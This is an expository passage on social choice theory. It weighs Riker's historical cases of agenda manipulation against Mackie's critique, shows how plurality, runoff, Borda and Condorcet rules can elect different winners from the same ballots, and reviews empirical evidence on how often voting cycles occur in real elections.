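| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
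| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |

Any two of these groups make a majority. Northern Democrats and Republicans prefer the amended bill to the original. Southern Democrats and Republicans prefer no bill to the amended one. Both groups of Democrats prefer the original bill to no bill. So the original would have passed, but it failed once it was amended. Political scientists call this a killer amendment, and Finocchiaro and Jenkins show that one can succeed only if the three options form a cycle, at least when members vote sincerely.

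The Republicans may not have voted sincerely, though. Perhaps they preferred the original bill to the amended one and supported Powell's amendment only because they expected it to make the bill fail. In that case there was no cycle, and the original bill was a Condorcet winner that lost because of strategic voting. Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, says that Riker's first account left both possibilities open, while a later account dropped the cycle and revised the estimates of members' preferences.

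Either way, Riker had to explain why northern Democrats did not protect the original bill by voting against the amendment. They preferred the original bill to nothing, and the danger was publicly known. The Crimson had predicted months earlier that the amendment would probably end any chance of school aid, though it expected Southern senators to block the aid. Riker later answered that the northern Democrats could not risk voting against desegregation because their constituents would not understand the manoeuvre.

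Mackie thinks events in 1957 refute this explanation. The same issues came up again, and the members who had failed to vote strategically in 1956 now voted against the desegregation amendment. The Clarence Mitchell Papers' *1957-1960 Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation* records that the House rejected the amendment that year and then killed the school bill anyway.

The House never voted in 1956 on a choice between the original bill and no bill, so Riker had to infer that a majority preferred the bill. Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers, John Gilmour, and Mackie all question whether enough southern Democrats supported it. If too few did, a majority would have preferred no bill to either version, and the original would have failed even without the amendment. The defeat of an unamended school bill a year later makes this more plausible, though members' opinions could have changed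 by then.

Finocchiaro and Jenkins report newer evidence in Riker's favour. In 2003 C. Lawrence Evans and colleagues published party whips' counts of how members expected to vote on the original bill. Enough southern Democrats supported it or leaned towards supporting it for the bill to pass easily. Evans and his colleagues conclude that there was a cycle and that the amendment did kill the bill. Whip counts are imperfect, since a member who leans yes in private can still vote no, but they are direct evidence of how the House would have voted on the original bill, a vote it never held.

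Mackie and Evans could both be right. There may have been a cycle in 1956, even if Riker was wrong about why northern Democrats failed to stop the amendment. They might have learned from what happened. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that a killer amendment can work, but not that members are helpless against one.

The case is also awkward for Riker's broader argument. Riker says that observers usually cannot know voters' preferences, but here people predicted the result from those preferences months in advance. Mackie, as Dowding reports, objects more generally that nobody can manipulate an agenda successfully without a good idea of what the voters want. Riker could reply that insiders know things that the public does not. That would save the claim that some manipulation goes undetected, but it would also mean that some people do know voters' preferences.

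### The Wilmot Proviso and the election of 1860

Riker argued that another cycle occurred in the 1840s. President Polk had asked Congress for money to help settle the war with Mexico. The Wilmot Proviso, an amendment, would have banned slavery in any land acquired from Mexico. Levmore's *Public Choice Defended* lists the three options in the cycle as the money without the ban, the money with the ban, and no money at all.

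Riker had to estimate what groups of members really preferred, because the voting record alone does not establish this cycle. In August 1846 the House approved the money with the ban attached, and the Senate ended its session without voting on the bill. The House votes therefore do not show that a majority preferred no money to the amended bill. Mackie disputes the evidence for a cycle.

Riker made a more ambitious claim about the election of 1860. He thought that politicians who keep losing on the main issue can sometimes win by raising a new issue that splits the majority. He called this art of political strategy heresthetics. In his account, the issue of slavery split the coalition that had dominated American politics, and the process ended with Abraham Lincoln's victory and the Civil War. Lincoln won about 40 per cent of the popular vote against three main opponents. The ballots recorded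 only first choices, so any claim about who would have beaten whom in head-to-head votes depends on estimates.

In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie (2003) rejects the claim that arbitrary manipulation of issues caused the war. Even if Riker's history is correct, it is hard to call the result arbitrary. Politicians may have had selfish reasons for raising the issue of slavery, but it could split a coalition only because voters and legislators cared about it so much. An outcome that changes when people attend to something they care about is still related to their preferences.

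### How much do the cases prove?

Mackie devotes eight of his book's eighteen chapters to manipulation. Dowding calls Mackie's examination of the historical cases the best part of the book, and reports the critics' complaint that Riker's school found only a dozen or so examples in nearly 3,000 years of politics. Mackie does not deny that politicians try to control agendas, but he argues that nobody has shown them succeeding, because other professional politicians are hard to fool.

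A systematic search supports the claim that killer amendments rarely succeed, but perhaps not the claim that they never do. Finocchiaro and Jenkins examined House votes from 1953 to 2004 for bills that failed after members had amended them. They checked whether the vote on the amendment and the vote on the bill divided members along different lines, then studied the remaining cases individually. Five amendments appeared to have killed their bills, including four that earlier researchers had not identified. This method can miss other forms of agenda control, such as a leader keeping a popular proposal off the floor.

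Levmore thinks that Mackie concludes too much from the failure of Riker's examples. In Levmore's analogy, a doctor's good theory that obesity causes heart attacks is still useful even if the doctor's own patients turn out to have had something else. This argument defends the theorems, which never depended on Riker's historical examples. It gives less support to Riker's claim that manipulation is everywhere, because a claim about how often something happens needs its own evidence.

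Levmore also doubts that small cycles are harmless. Suppose a majority wants to give Egypt a billion dollars in aid. An opponent can propose giving 1.2 billion, or requiring Egypt to spend the money in the United States, and keep adding versions until one splits the majority. Mackie would regard a cycle among such similar policies as benign. Levmore replies that an extra 200 million dollars matters a great deal to people whose programme loses its funding as a result.

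Levmore thinks Congress is a bad place to look for cycles because it has two fairly disciplined parties, it votes yes or no on one motion at a time, and members can usually ask to vote on parts of a proposal separately. He expects more cycles when a class chooses a date for a make-up lecture, or in presidential primaries with many candidates. He doubts, for example, that Jimmy Carter in 1976 or Bill Clinton in 1992 would have beaten every rival for the nomination head to head. Even if he is right, that would not show there was a cycle, because one of those rivals might have beaten everyone else.

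## Can fair rules pick different winners from the same ballots?

A chair who controls the agenda can exploit a cycle, but voting rules can disagree even when there is no cycle and nobody is manipulating anything. Malkevitch (2022), in *Making Voting Equitable*, gives an example with 55 voters and five options:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
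| 18 | A | D | E | C | B |
| 12 | B | E | D | C | A |
| 10 | C | B | E | D | A |
| 9 | D | C | E | B | A |
| 4 | E | B | D | C | A |
| 2 | E | C | D | B | A |

Five well-known rules elect five different winners from this profile.

### Five rules, five winners

Plurality elects A, which has 18 first places. B has 12, C has 10, D has 9 and E has 6.

In a two-candidate runoff, A and B go through to the second vote. The 37 voters who did not put A first all put A last, so B wins by 37 to 18.

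Instant runoff removes one option at a time, and C wins:

| Round | A | B | C | D | E | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 6 | E |
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 9 | | D |
| 3 | 18 | 16 | 21 | | | B |
| 4 | 18 | | 37 | | | A |

C starts in third place but gains two of E's ballots and all nine of D's, which puts it ahead of B. Under the two-candidate runoff, B had gone straight to the final.

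The last two rules both depend on pairwise comparisons. Each row below gives the number of voters who prefer that option to each of the others:

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Over D | Over E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 72 |
| B | 37 | | 16 | 26 | 22 | 101 |
| C | 37 | 39 | | 12 | 19 | 107 |
| D | 37 | 29 | 43 | | 27 | 136 |
| E | 37 | 33 | 36 | 28 | | 134 |

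E beats every other option by a majority, so it is the Condorcet winner. Malkevitch points out that the totals on the right are the Borda scores, because an option gets one point each time a voter ranks it above another. D wins the Borda count by 136 to 134. D loses to E head-to-head by one vote, but it beats C by 43 to 12, while E beats C by only 36 to 19. The Borda count adds up the support in all these comparisons, so D's large win over C more than makes up for its narrow loss to E.

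This profile has no cycle, since every pairwise majority fits the ranking E, D, C, B, A. Plurality ranks the options in exactly the opposite order. The outcome can therefore depend on the voting rule even when there is no cycle and a Condorcet winner exists, a point Kurrild-Klitgaard also makes.

Someone who thinks a Condorcet winner should always win will say that E is the right answer and that the other four rules give the wrong one. That may be so, but it needs an argument because, according to the American Mathematical Society's column, one can give an appealing explanation in support of any of the five rules.

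### Changing only the points

These five rules work quite differently, so it is perhaps no surprise that they disagree. But positional rules can also disagree among themselves, although they differ only in how many points they give for each place. Saari (2008) shows this in *Mathematics and Voting* with an example of eleven voters. Three rank the options A, B, C; two rank them A, C, B; two B, C, A; and four C, B, A.

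| Points for first, second and third | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (plurality) | 5 | 2 | 4 | A, C, B |
| 2, 1, 0 (Borda count) | 10 | 11 | 12 | C, B, A |
| 1, 1, 0 (vote for two) | 5 | 9 | 8 | B, C, A |

B comes last under plurality and first if everybody votes for two. Rules in between give 1 point for a first place and s points for a second place, where s is between 0 and 1. A gets 5 points, B gets 2 + 7s and C gets 4 + 4s. As s rises, C overtakes A at 1/4, B overtakes A at 3/7, and B overtakes C at 2/3. The same ballots therefore produce four rankings without ties: A, C, B; then C, A, B; then C, B, A; then B, C, A.

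Saari built the example by starting with one voter who ranks the options C, B, A and adding five pairs of voters, with the two voters in each pair ranking the options in exactly opposite orders. Each pair cancels out in every pairwise vote, so the majority ranking is still C, B, A, with each comparison won by 6 to 5. Each pair also cancels out under the Borda count, because it gives every option two points. The pairs don't cancel out under other positional rules. For example, an ACB voter and a BCA voter give A and B one first place each and C none, so plurality puts C behind. If each votes for two options instead, C gets two points while A and B get one each.

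For three options, Saari finds that pairs of opposite rankings account for every disagreement among positional rules. Roughly speaking, when two camps disagree about the best and worst options but agree on the middle one, the number of points a rule gives for second place determines how well the middle option does.

### How many rankings can one profile produce?

Saari (1991) showed in *Millions of Election Outcomes from a Single Profile* that, as the points vary, a profile of n options can yield up to (n − 1)(n − 1)! different rankings without ties. Here (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. Some profiles reach this maximum.

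| Options | Possible rankings | Most that one profile can yield |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 5 | 120 | 96 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 3,265,920 |

With four or more options, some sets of ballots allow every option to finish in every place, from first to last, depending on how many points a rule gives each position on the ballot.

The reason is that every positional rule is a weighted mix of simpler counts. In a "vote for k" count, each voter gives one point to each of their top k options. The Borda count for three options is the sum of "vote for one" and "vote for two", since a first place earns a point in both counts and a second place earns a point in only one. In general, suppose a rule gives w₁ points for first place, w₂ for second and so on, with nothing for last place. If T₁ is the number of voters who put an option first, T₂ the number who put it in their top two, and so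 on, then its total is

(w₁ − w₂)T₁ + (w₂ − w₃)T₂ + … + wₙ₋₁Tₙ₋₁.

With three options, there are only two counts to mix, T₁ and T₂, and the ranking depends on how much weight each one gets. As weight moves from T₁ to T₂, every option's total changes at a steady rate, so any two options can swap places at most once. Three options form three pairs, so there are at most three swaps and four rankings. With ten options, there are nine counts to mix and 45 pairs that can swap, so far more rankings are possible.

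Anderson, Camara and Pike (2019), in *Positional Voting and Doubly Stochastic Matrices*, give an elementary proof of Saari's maximum for any number of options. They also prove that the mixes of these counts give exactly the rankings that positional rules can produce. They point out that a dishonest official who knew the ballots could search the mixes for one that elects their favourite, then announce the matching points.

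Such an official would have an easy time with the 55 voters. These are their "vote for k" counts:

| Voters who rank the option in their | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 18 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Top two | 18 | 26 | 21 | 27 | 18 |
| Top three | 18 | 26 | 21 | 45 | 55 |
| Top four | 18 | 37 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

By choosing which rows to add together, the official can elect any of the five options:

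| Points from first place to fifth | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | A with 18 | B with 12 |
| 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | B with 38 | A and D with 36 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | C with 65 | D with 64 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | D with 136 | E with 134 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | E with 55 | D with 45 |

However, it is hard to think of a reason for using 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 except that it makes C win. The same problem weakens Saari's maximum as evidence for Riker's view that rules with comparable claims to fairness can disagree. The three million rankings include the results of every set of points that never gives more for a lower place, and few people would defend most of those sets. The maximum also doesn't describe a typical profile, though Saari cites a model of close three-candidate elections in which the ranking depends on the points 69 per cent of the time. Malkevitch's example is better evidence for Riker's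 view because people use or recommend all five of its rules.

### Spacecraft and space debris

In the 1970s, NASA had to choose trajectories for two spacecraft, later named Voyager 1 and 2, that would fly past Jupiter and Saturn. *An Actual Application of Collective Choice Theory to the Selection of Trajectories* (Dyer and Miles, 1976) describes how about eighty scientists were divided by specialism into eleven teams. Each team ranked 32 candidate pairs of trajectories and gave each pair a numerical value.

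Riker used the case to show that the voting rule can change the outcome of real decisions. As Kurrild-Klitgaard recounts it, analysts applied four methods to the teams' rankings, including pairwise comparison. Two methods chose one pair of trajectories, the other two chose another, and plurality would have chosen a third. No two methods ranked the full set of candidates the same way.

Dyer and Miles report that the scientists used the results as an aid in choosing, so they were not bound by what a formula gave them. A group like this can compare the winners under several rules and then discuss them, but voters in a general election cannot, because the law fixes one rule in advance.

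Space debris provides a more recent case, and its data show how far apart the rules are. In 2021, eleven teams of experts each listed the 50 derelict objects in low Earth orbit that worried them most. Laruelle, Silva and Deschamps (2025), in *Most-concerning derelict objects in LEO*, applied different rules to the lists and got three different objects in first place:

- The original study multiplied each object's Borda score by the number of lists that included it. Object 22566 came first, and it was the only one on all eleven lists.
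- The Borda count alone puts object 22220 first, with 371 points to 368 for object 22566.
- Object 27006 is the Condorcet winner. It appears on only eight lists, but four teams put it first.

The three rules nevertheless produce the same top eight, out of 273 objects that at least one team listed. (The third rule ranks objects by how many others they beat in pairwise comparisons.) Laruelle and colleagues mention an emerging view that space agencies should remove about five to ten large pieces of debris a year. If the agencies could remove eight, they would choose the same ones under any of these rules.

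The rules disagree about first place partly because the leading objects are so close. Leaving out a single team often changes the winner too, even under the same rule. So the choice of rule mattered here in roughly the same way as the choice of experts, and neither could have moved an object from the bottom of the lists to the top.

### Voting issue by issue

A group can also get one result by voting on a package and another by voting on its parts. Suppose five voters choose between two parties, X and Y, that disagree about taxes, schools and roads. The first voter agrees with X on everything except roads, the second on everything except schools, and the third on everything except taxes. The other two agree with Y on everything. If all five vote for the party they agree with on more issues, X wins by 3 to 2. But if they vote on each issue separately, Y's position wins all three votes by 3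 to 2, because on each issue one of X's supporters sides with Y. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox, after the Russian writer Moisey Ostrogorsky. Unlike the disagreement over the 55 voters, this paradox involves a cycle. If the group starts with X's package and switches to Y's position on one issue at a time, a majority supports each of the three changes. The group ends up with Y's package, but a majority prefers the X package it started with.

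### What the rules cannot do

Voters' preferences do not settle the winner in these examples, but they still rule out any option that everyone ranks below the same alternative. Pairwise comparison and the Borda count never elect such an option, because they meet Arrow's Pareto condition. Ties aside, the other three rules never do either. Suppose all 55 voters rank a sixth option, F, immediately below E. F has no first places, so it cannot win under plurality or reach the second vote of a two-candidate runoff, and instant runoff eliminates it in the first round.

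(F can still change who wins, because the Borda count fails Arrow's independence condition. With F on the ballot, E beats D by 189 to 163.)

Plurality can elect an option that loses every pairwise vote. Here it elects A, which loses to each of the others by 37 to 18. Neither pairwise comparison nor the two kinds of runoff can elect such an option, since a runoff winner must either have a majority of first places or win a final vote between two options.

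The Borda count also never elects an option that loses every pairwise vote, as the pairwise table shows. Each of the 55 voters gives one point in each of ten comparisons, for a total of 550 points, or an average of 110 per option. An option that loses all four of its pairwise votes gets at most 27 points from each, or 108 in total, which is below the average, so some other option must score higher. The argument works for any number of voters and options, because losing a vote always means getting less than half the points available in it. It also shows that a Condorcet winner always scores above the average, so E could lose the Borda count but could not come last. Saari proves that, with three options, the Borda count is the only positional rule that never elects an option that loses every pairwise vote.

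His maximum also means that, for any profile with n options, at least 1/n of the possible rankings cannot result from any positional rule. For his eleven voters, the two impossible rankings are A, B, C and B, A, C. These are the only rankings that put C last, so C cannot finish last under any choice of points.

Sometimes the points make no difference to the winner. If one option leads in every "vote for k" count, it wins under every positional rule, because each of these rules is a mix of those counts. Even an official who knew all the ballots could not then change the winner by changing the points.

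## How often do cycles and disagreements between rules occur in real votes?

Theorists designed most of the profiles in the earlier sections to produce a cycle or a disagreement between rules. To find out how common such profiles are, researchers have calculated how often they would arise among imaginary voters and looked for them in real ballots and surveys. The two methods give very different results.

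### Voters who choose at random

The best-known calculation assumes an "impartial culture", in which every voter picks a ranking independently and every ranking is equally likely. With three options and a very large electorate, the chance of a cycle is about 8.8 per cent.

We can derive this from the three claims that make up a cycle: A over B, B over C and C over A. A cycle occurs if majorities accept all three or reject all three. If voters tossed a separate coin for each claim, each of these results would have a chance of 1/8, and the total would be 25 per cent. But a consistent voter who accepts one of the claims accepts each of the others only a third of the time. This gives the three votes a correlation of −1/3, and the chance of a cycle falls to

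2 × [1/8 − (3/4π) arcsin(1/3)] ≈ 8.8%.

The chance grows quickly with the number of options. Smith (2009), in *The Romanian 2009 presidential election featured one or more high Condorcet cycles*, collects the chance that no Condorcet winner exists under several models:

| Options | Impartial culture | Every split of the electorate equally likely | Model fitted to real votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% | 6.3% | 1.2% |
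| 4 | 17.5% | 16.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 51% | | |
| 30 | | | 25% |

The third column assumes that every possible division of voters among the rankings is equally likely. The last column uses a model that Nicolaus Tideman fitted to real votes in 2006.

Riker relied on calculations like those for impartial culture. According to Kurrild-Klitgaard, they led Riker to argue that cycles are almost universal but hard to see. Later researchers changed the assumptions slightly, for example by allowing ties or giving groups of voters similar preferences, and found that cycles could become rather rare. Ties alone have a modest effect. If voters may rank two of the three options as equal, and all 12 resulting rankings are equally likely, the chance falls to about 5.4 per cent. (Smith's table gives 2.68 per cent, which is the chance of a cycle in one particular direction.)

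Shared preferences matter much more. Under impartial culture, every pairwise vote is an expected tie, so chance alone decides the winner. Suppose 1 per cent of a million voters rank the options A, B, C and everyone else chooses at random. The random voters will usually leave each pairwise margin within 2,000 votes of zero. The other 10,000 voters add 10,000 votes to A's leads over B and C and to B's lead over C, so a cycle is practically impossible. Among 1,000 voters, the same 1 per cent would add only ten votes to each lead, and the chance of a cycle would barely change.

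A small departure can also make a cycle almost certain. If the 10,000 voters split evenly among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, they add about 3,300 votes to the margin in each link of a cycle. So the 8.8 per cent applies only to an electorate with no overall leaning. How often real electorates have cycles depends on which way they lean.

### Positional rules in a three-way tie

Saari and Tataru made a similar calculation for positional rules. They assumed that voters are independent, that the six rankings of three candidates are equally common on average, and that the number of voters grows without limit. As the points for second place rise from zero to the number given for first place, the ranking of the candidates stays the same in 31 per cent of cases. There is one swap between two candidates in 44 per cent of cases, two swaps in 19 per cent and three in 6 per cent, which together make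 up the 69 per cent mentioned earlier.

The winner changes less often than the ranking. A single swap is equally likely to involve the top two candidates or the bottom two, because turning every ballot upside down changes one case into the other. Two or three swaps always change the winner. The winner therefore depends on the points in about 47 per cent of cases: 22 per cent with a single swap of the top two, 19 per cent with two swaps and 6 per cent with three.

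In this model, a "close" election with a million voters is typically one in which all three candidates are within 1,000 first-place rankings of each other. Few real elections are that close, so we can learn little from the estimate about how often the choice of points matters in ordinary elections.

### Cycles in ranked ballots

In 2009 Smith doubted that even 100 major government elections had enough public data to detect a cycle, but much more data is now available.

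Some of the early evidence comes from the American Psychological Association, where thousands of members rank five candidates for president. *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* (Regenwetter, Kim, Kantor and colleagues, 2007) studied four of these elections and found that pairwise comparison, the Borda count and plurality largely agreed. *Consensus in organizations* (Popov, Popova and Regenwetter, 2014) extended this work to seven rules and twelve elections, each with about 13,000 to 20,000 voters, and found virtually no cycles. The rules agreed very closely, especially about the best and worst candidates, even in much smaller samples drawn from the ballots.

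Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, a paper proposing a new voting rule, looked for Condorcet winners in four larger collections:

| Votes | Number | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-ballot elections | 538 | 536 (99.6%) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 328 (100%) |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) |

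Only 16 of the 1,936 elections lacked a Condorcet winner. The US figure includes 28 elections held by the American Psychological Association, so it partly overlaps with the earlier evidence. The rarity of cycles in these elections is still strong evidence against the view that cycles are common but hidden by poor data. Riker could object that some ballots may be insincere, but strategic voters would have to hide cycles very consistently to produce these results.

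Both US exceptions were extremely close. In a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis with roughly 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight of the voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had ranked Arab higher instead, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Nick Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557 votes, Mike Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

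Most of the Scottish elections filled several seats at once, so a cycle there need not affect who gets elected. In one Aberdeenshire ward in 2022, three of the eight candidates formed a cycle and each beat the other five. Those three won the ward's three seats.

### Online polls and other small votes

The online polls look much worse, with no Condorcet winner in 26 per cent of them. They come from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service (CIVS), a free website that anyone can use to run a vote. But Todd and Volić require a Condorcet winner to strictly beat every rival, so they count a poll as having none if the two leading options tie. If four friends split evenly between two restaurants, for example, there is no Condorcet winner but there is no cycle either. The 26 per cent is therefore an upper limit on how many of these polls have a cycle at the top. (The paper also gives a total of 18,345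 votes with a Condorcet winner, which covers all four collections.)

Ties are much more likely in small votes. The polls with a Condorcet winner had an average of 33 ballots and nine options, and some polls had far fewer voters. CIVS's *Conditions of data release* set a minimum of three voters per poll. To protect privacy, the service also removes about 10 per cent of ballots at random, which can create or break a tie.

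In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2023) collected rankings from sources such as motor races, music charts and university league tables. They drew 500 samples from each source, each with 30 "voters" and 15 options. In 86 per cent of the samples, one option beat every other. In another 8 per cent, an option never lost but tied at least once. In the remaining 6 per cent, every option lost to at least one other, which means there was a cycle.

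The figures varied widely between sources. When twelve measures of the quality of life in different cities were treated as voters, only 37 per cent of samples had a strict Condorcet winner and about 35 per cent had no unbeaten option. Unlike people, these "voters" are indicators that measure quite different things, but the result is still a good reason not to apply the election figures to every kind of collective choice. A committee that ranks 15 projects on several unrelated criteria may have more in common with the city rankings than with an Australian election.

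### National elections

Most countries do not use ranked ballots for national elections, so researchers have to estimate voters' rankings from surveys. Barbaro and Kurella (2025) did this in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, using surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. More than 424,000 respondents rated parties or presidential candidates on an eleven-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella converted these ratings into rankings.

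Of the 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections, only Peru's 2011 presidential election had a cycle at the top. To allow for sampling error, the researchers drew 10,000 new samples from the respondents in each survey. For Peru, 74 per cent of the new samples had no cycle. When the researchers gave more weight to groups of voters that the survey had under-represented, none of the samples had a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 97 per cent of them. For Croatia's 2007 election, however, weighting produced cycles in 11 per cent of the samples.

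A Condorcet winner can also exist when less popular options form a cycle. An earlier version of the study by Barbaro and Kurella checked every set of three parties or candidates in each election and found a cycle in only 5 of the 8,099 sets.

Barbaro and Kurella mention a study of 196 parliamentary elections by Desai and Kalandrakis, which found at least one unbeaten party in every election so, like their own results, it does not point to cycles at the top. The study can seem to contradict theirs because it also found that in most elections no party strictly beat all the others.

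Other researchers have reported cycles in individual national elections. Barbaro and Kurella consider two earlier cases, Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016, to be likely cycles.

### Romania in 2009

Smith's case is the Romanian presidential election of 2009. Traian Basescu led the first round with 32.4 per cent of the vote, Mircea Geoana had 31.2 per cent, and Sorin Oprescu came sixth with 3.2 per cent. Basescu then beat Geoana in the runoff by 50.3 to 49.7 per cent, a margin of 70,048 votes. Smith concluded from polls about other possible runoffs, with 99.7 per cent confidence, that majorities also preferred Geoana to Oprescu and Oprescu to Basescu, which would complete a cycle.

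The evidence is weaker than the 99.7 per cent suggests. Smith found many polls comparing Oprescu with Basescu, and most put Oprescu ahead. But only two polls compared Geoana with Oprescu, and neither shows a full cycle on its own:

| Poll | Geoana against Oprescu | Oprescu against Basescu | Basescu against Geoana |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURS, October | 53 to 47 | 52 to 48 | 50 to 50 |
| INSOMAR, November | 54.8 to 45.2 | 46.8 to 53.2 | 46.9 to 53.1 |

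The first poll has a tie where the cycle needs a win for Basescu. The second fits a consistent ranking of Geoana, Basescu, Oprescu.

Smith's confidence figure also assumes that the pollsters drew independent samples from the people who actually voted. This assumption fails for the one pair that faced each other in a real runoff. Smith acknowledges that the same method would have predicted with overwhelming confidence that Geoana would beat Basescu, but Basescu won. The Robert Schuman Foundation noted that pollsters had put Geoana at around 54 per cent.

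Voters abroad explain part of the error. They gave Basescu about 79 per cent of their nearly 147,000 votes, and without them Geoana would have won by 14,738. Smith presumes that the pollsters never reached them, and The Monkey Cage's *Election Reports* (2009) confirm that the exit polls covered only Romania. The evidence for the cycle therefore combines Basescu's win over Geoana in the whole electorate with two results from polls of people in Romania. Within Romania, Geoana beat Basescu and, according to the polls, Oprescu too, so there was no cycle among the three. There may have been one in the whole electorate, but nobody asked the voters abroad about Oprescu.

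### How often different rules choose the same winner

Even when cycles are rare, the choice of rule can change the winner. In Boehmer and Schaar's samples, instant runoff and the two-candidate runoff agreed most often, in 96 per cent of cases, and plurality and the Borda count agreed least often, in 74 per cent. When there was no strict Condorcet winner, the two runoff rules still agreed 82 per cent of the time, but agreement between every other pair of rules fell by 27 to 48 percentage points.

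US elections give similar figures. In an earlier study by McCune and McCune, cited in Fox and Bruyns (2025), *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, the lowest agreement between any two rules was about 76 per cent, again for plurality and a version of the Borda count. Fox and Bruyns applied five versions of the Borda count to 421 elections, and all five chose the same winner in 91 per cent of them. Depending on the version, the Borda count failed to elect an existing Condorcet winner in 2.6 to 5.5 per cent of elections. They cite a rate of 1.1 per cent for instant runoff, from a somewhat different set of elections. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy compared rules on about 4,000 real ranked-ballot elections and also found that instant runoff and Condorcet methods nearly always agree.

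These averages include many elections in which most rules could hardly disagree. In 228 of Fox and Bruyns's 421 elections, one candidate had a majority of first places. Such a candidate automatically wins under plurality, both kinds of runoff and pairwise comparison. The choice of rule matters more in the remaining elections, and some of those have become famous:

- In Burlington, Vermont, in 2009, instant runoff elected Bob Kiss as mayor. Plurality would have elected Kurt Wright, and the Condorcet winner was Andy Montroll.
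- In Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022, Mary Peltola won under instant runoff and would have won under plurality. Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner but had the fewest first places of the three main candidates, so instant runoff eliminated him first.
- In the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president in New York, Donovan Richards led Elizabeth Crowley by 192 first places out of about 195,000 ballots. Richards was the Condorcet winner, but all five versions of the Borda count would have elected Crowley.

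The Queens result was nearly a tie, so it is not surprising that different rules picked different candidates. The Alaskan disagreement is harder to attribute to a near-tie, because Begich would have beaten Peltola head-to-head by about 8,600 votes and Sarah Palin, the third candidate, by about 37,500. The choice of rule in Alaska decided whether a candidate with broad support but few first-choice votes could win.

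Plurality also misses Condorcet winners in national elections. In the earlier version of their study, Barbaro and Kurella found that the Condorcet winner came first in 79 per cent of presidential elections and was the largest party in 61 per cent of parliamentary elections with proportional representation. The Dutch party Democrats 66, for example, was the Condorcet winner in 2010 with 7 per cent of the vote. By contrast, the Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner in 93 per cent of all elections. The comparison is not quite fair to plurality, because the Borda and Condorcet winners both come from the same survey, while the plurality results come from actual votes. Sampling error and strategic voting could account for some of the difference.

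Their most extreme case is the Mexican presidential election of 2000. Vicente Fox won with the most votes, although the survey suggests he would have lost to each of his main rivals head-to-head. The Condorcet winner, Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, came third.

### What the ballots leave out

Many voters do not rank every candidate. In *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) looked at US elections with three candidates and no overwhelming favourite. In a typical one, about 35 per cent of voters ranked only one candidate, so we cannot tell how they would choose between the other two.

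Incomplete ballots can matter a great deal in a close election. In Oakland, 3,740 voters ranked only Resnick, so their ballots don't count in the comparison between Manigo and Hutchinson. Manigo's 46-vote lead in that comparison completes the cycle. If those voters had ranked the other two candidates, the cycle could easily have disappeared. Incomplete ballots could also be hiding a cycle in some other close election.

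The Borda count also needs a way to give points to unranked candidates. McCune and Wilson tried three on the Minneapolis ballots. Worlobah comes last if unranked candidates get no points, Gordon if they get half a point each, and Arab if they get one point each. This choice can change the result of an election with two candidates. In San Leandro, California, in 2018, 11,902 voters put Aguilar first and 11,358 put Thomas first. One version of the Borda count gives two points for first place, one for second, and none to a candidate left off the ballot. Thomas would have won under that version by 30,286 to 30,226, because more of Thomas's supporters left the other candidate off.

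The comparisons between rules also assume that voters would fill in their ballots the same way under each. Fox and Bruyns acknowledge that people who voted under instant runoff might have ranked the candidates differently in a Borda election. Under the version of Borda used for San Leandro, for instance, voters have a strong incentive to rank only their favourite. Different rules might also attract different candidates and campaigns, so we cannot infer from the agreement rates how often a country would have had a different government if it had always used another rule.

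Finally, ballots and surveys cover only some of the possible options. Parties choose candidates and put together programmes before voters rank anything, and this may remove options that would have been part of a cycle. The US elections in Todd and Volić's collection had five candidates on average. Barbaro and Kurella's surveys asked about at most nine parties or candidates, and the researchers had to exclude several US presidential elections because the surveys covered only two. With two options, a cycle is impossible, whatever people think of the candidates who lost in the primaries or never ran. In legislatures, by contrast, members can add options by proposing amendments. The low rate of cycles in elections is therefore good evidence about choices among established parties and candidates, but much weaker evidence about choices among all the policies a government could adopt.

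## Do shared ways of seeing an issue, or discussion, prevent cycles?

Cycles may be rare in elections because voters see the candidates in similar terms, for example as further left or right. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that a shared ordering of the options can rule out cycles, even when voters disagree sharply about which option is best.

### Preferences along a line

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears who must agree on the temperature of their porridge. Papa ranks the options hot, warm, cold. Mama ranks them cold, warm, hot, and Baby ranks them warm, hot, cold. All three rankings fit the ordering cold, warm, hot, because each bear likes an option less the further it is from the bear's favourite in either direction. Preferences that fit one ordering in this way are called single-peaked.

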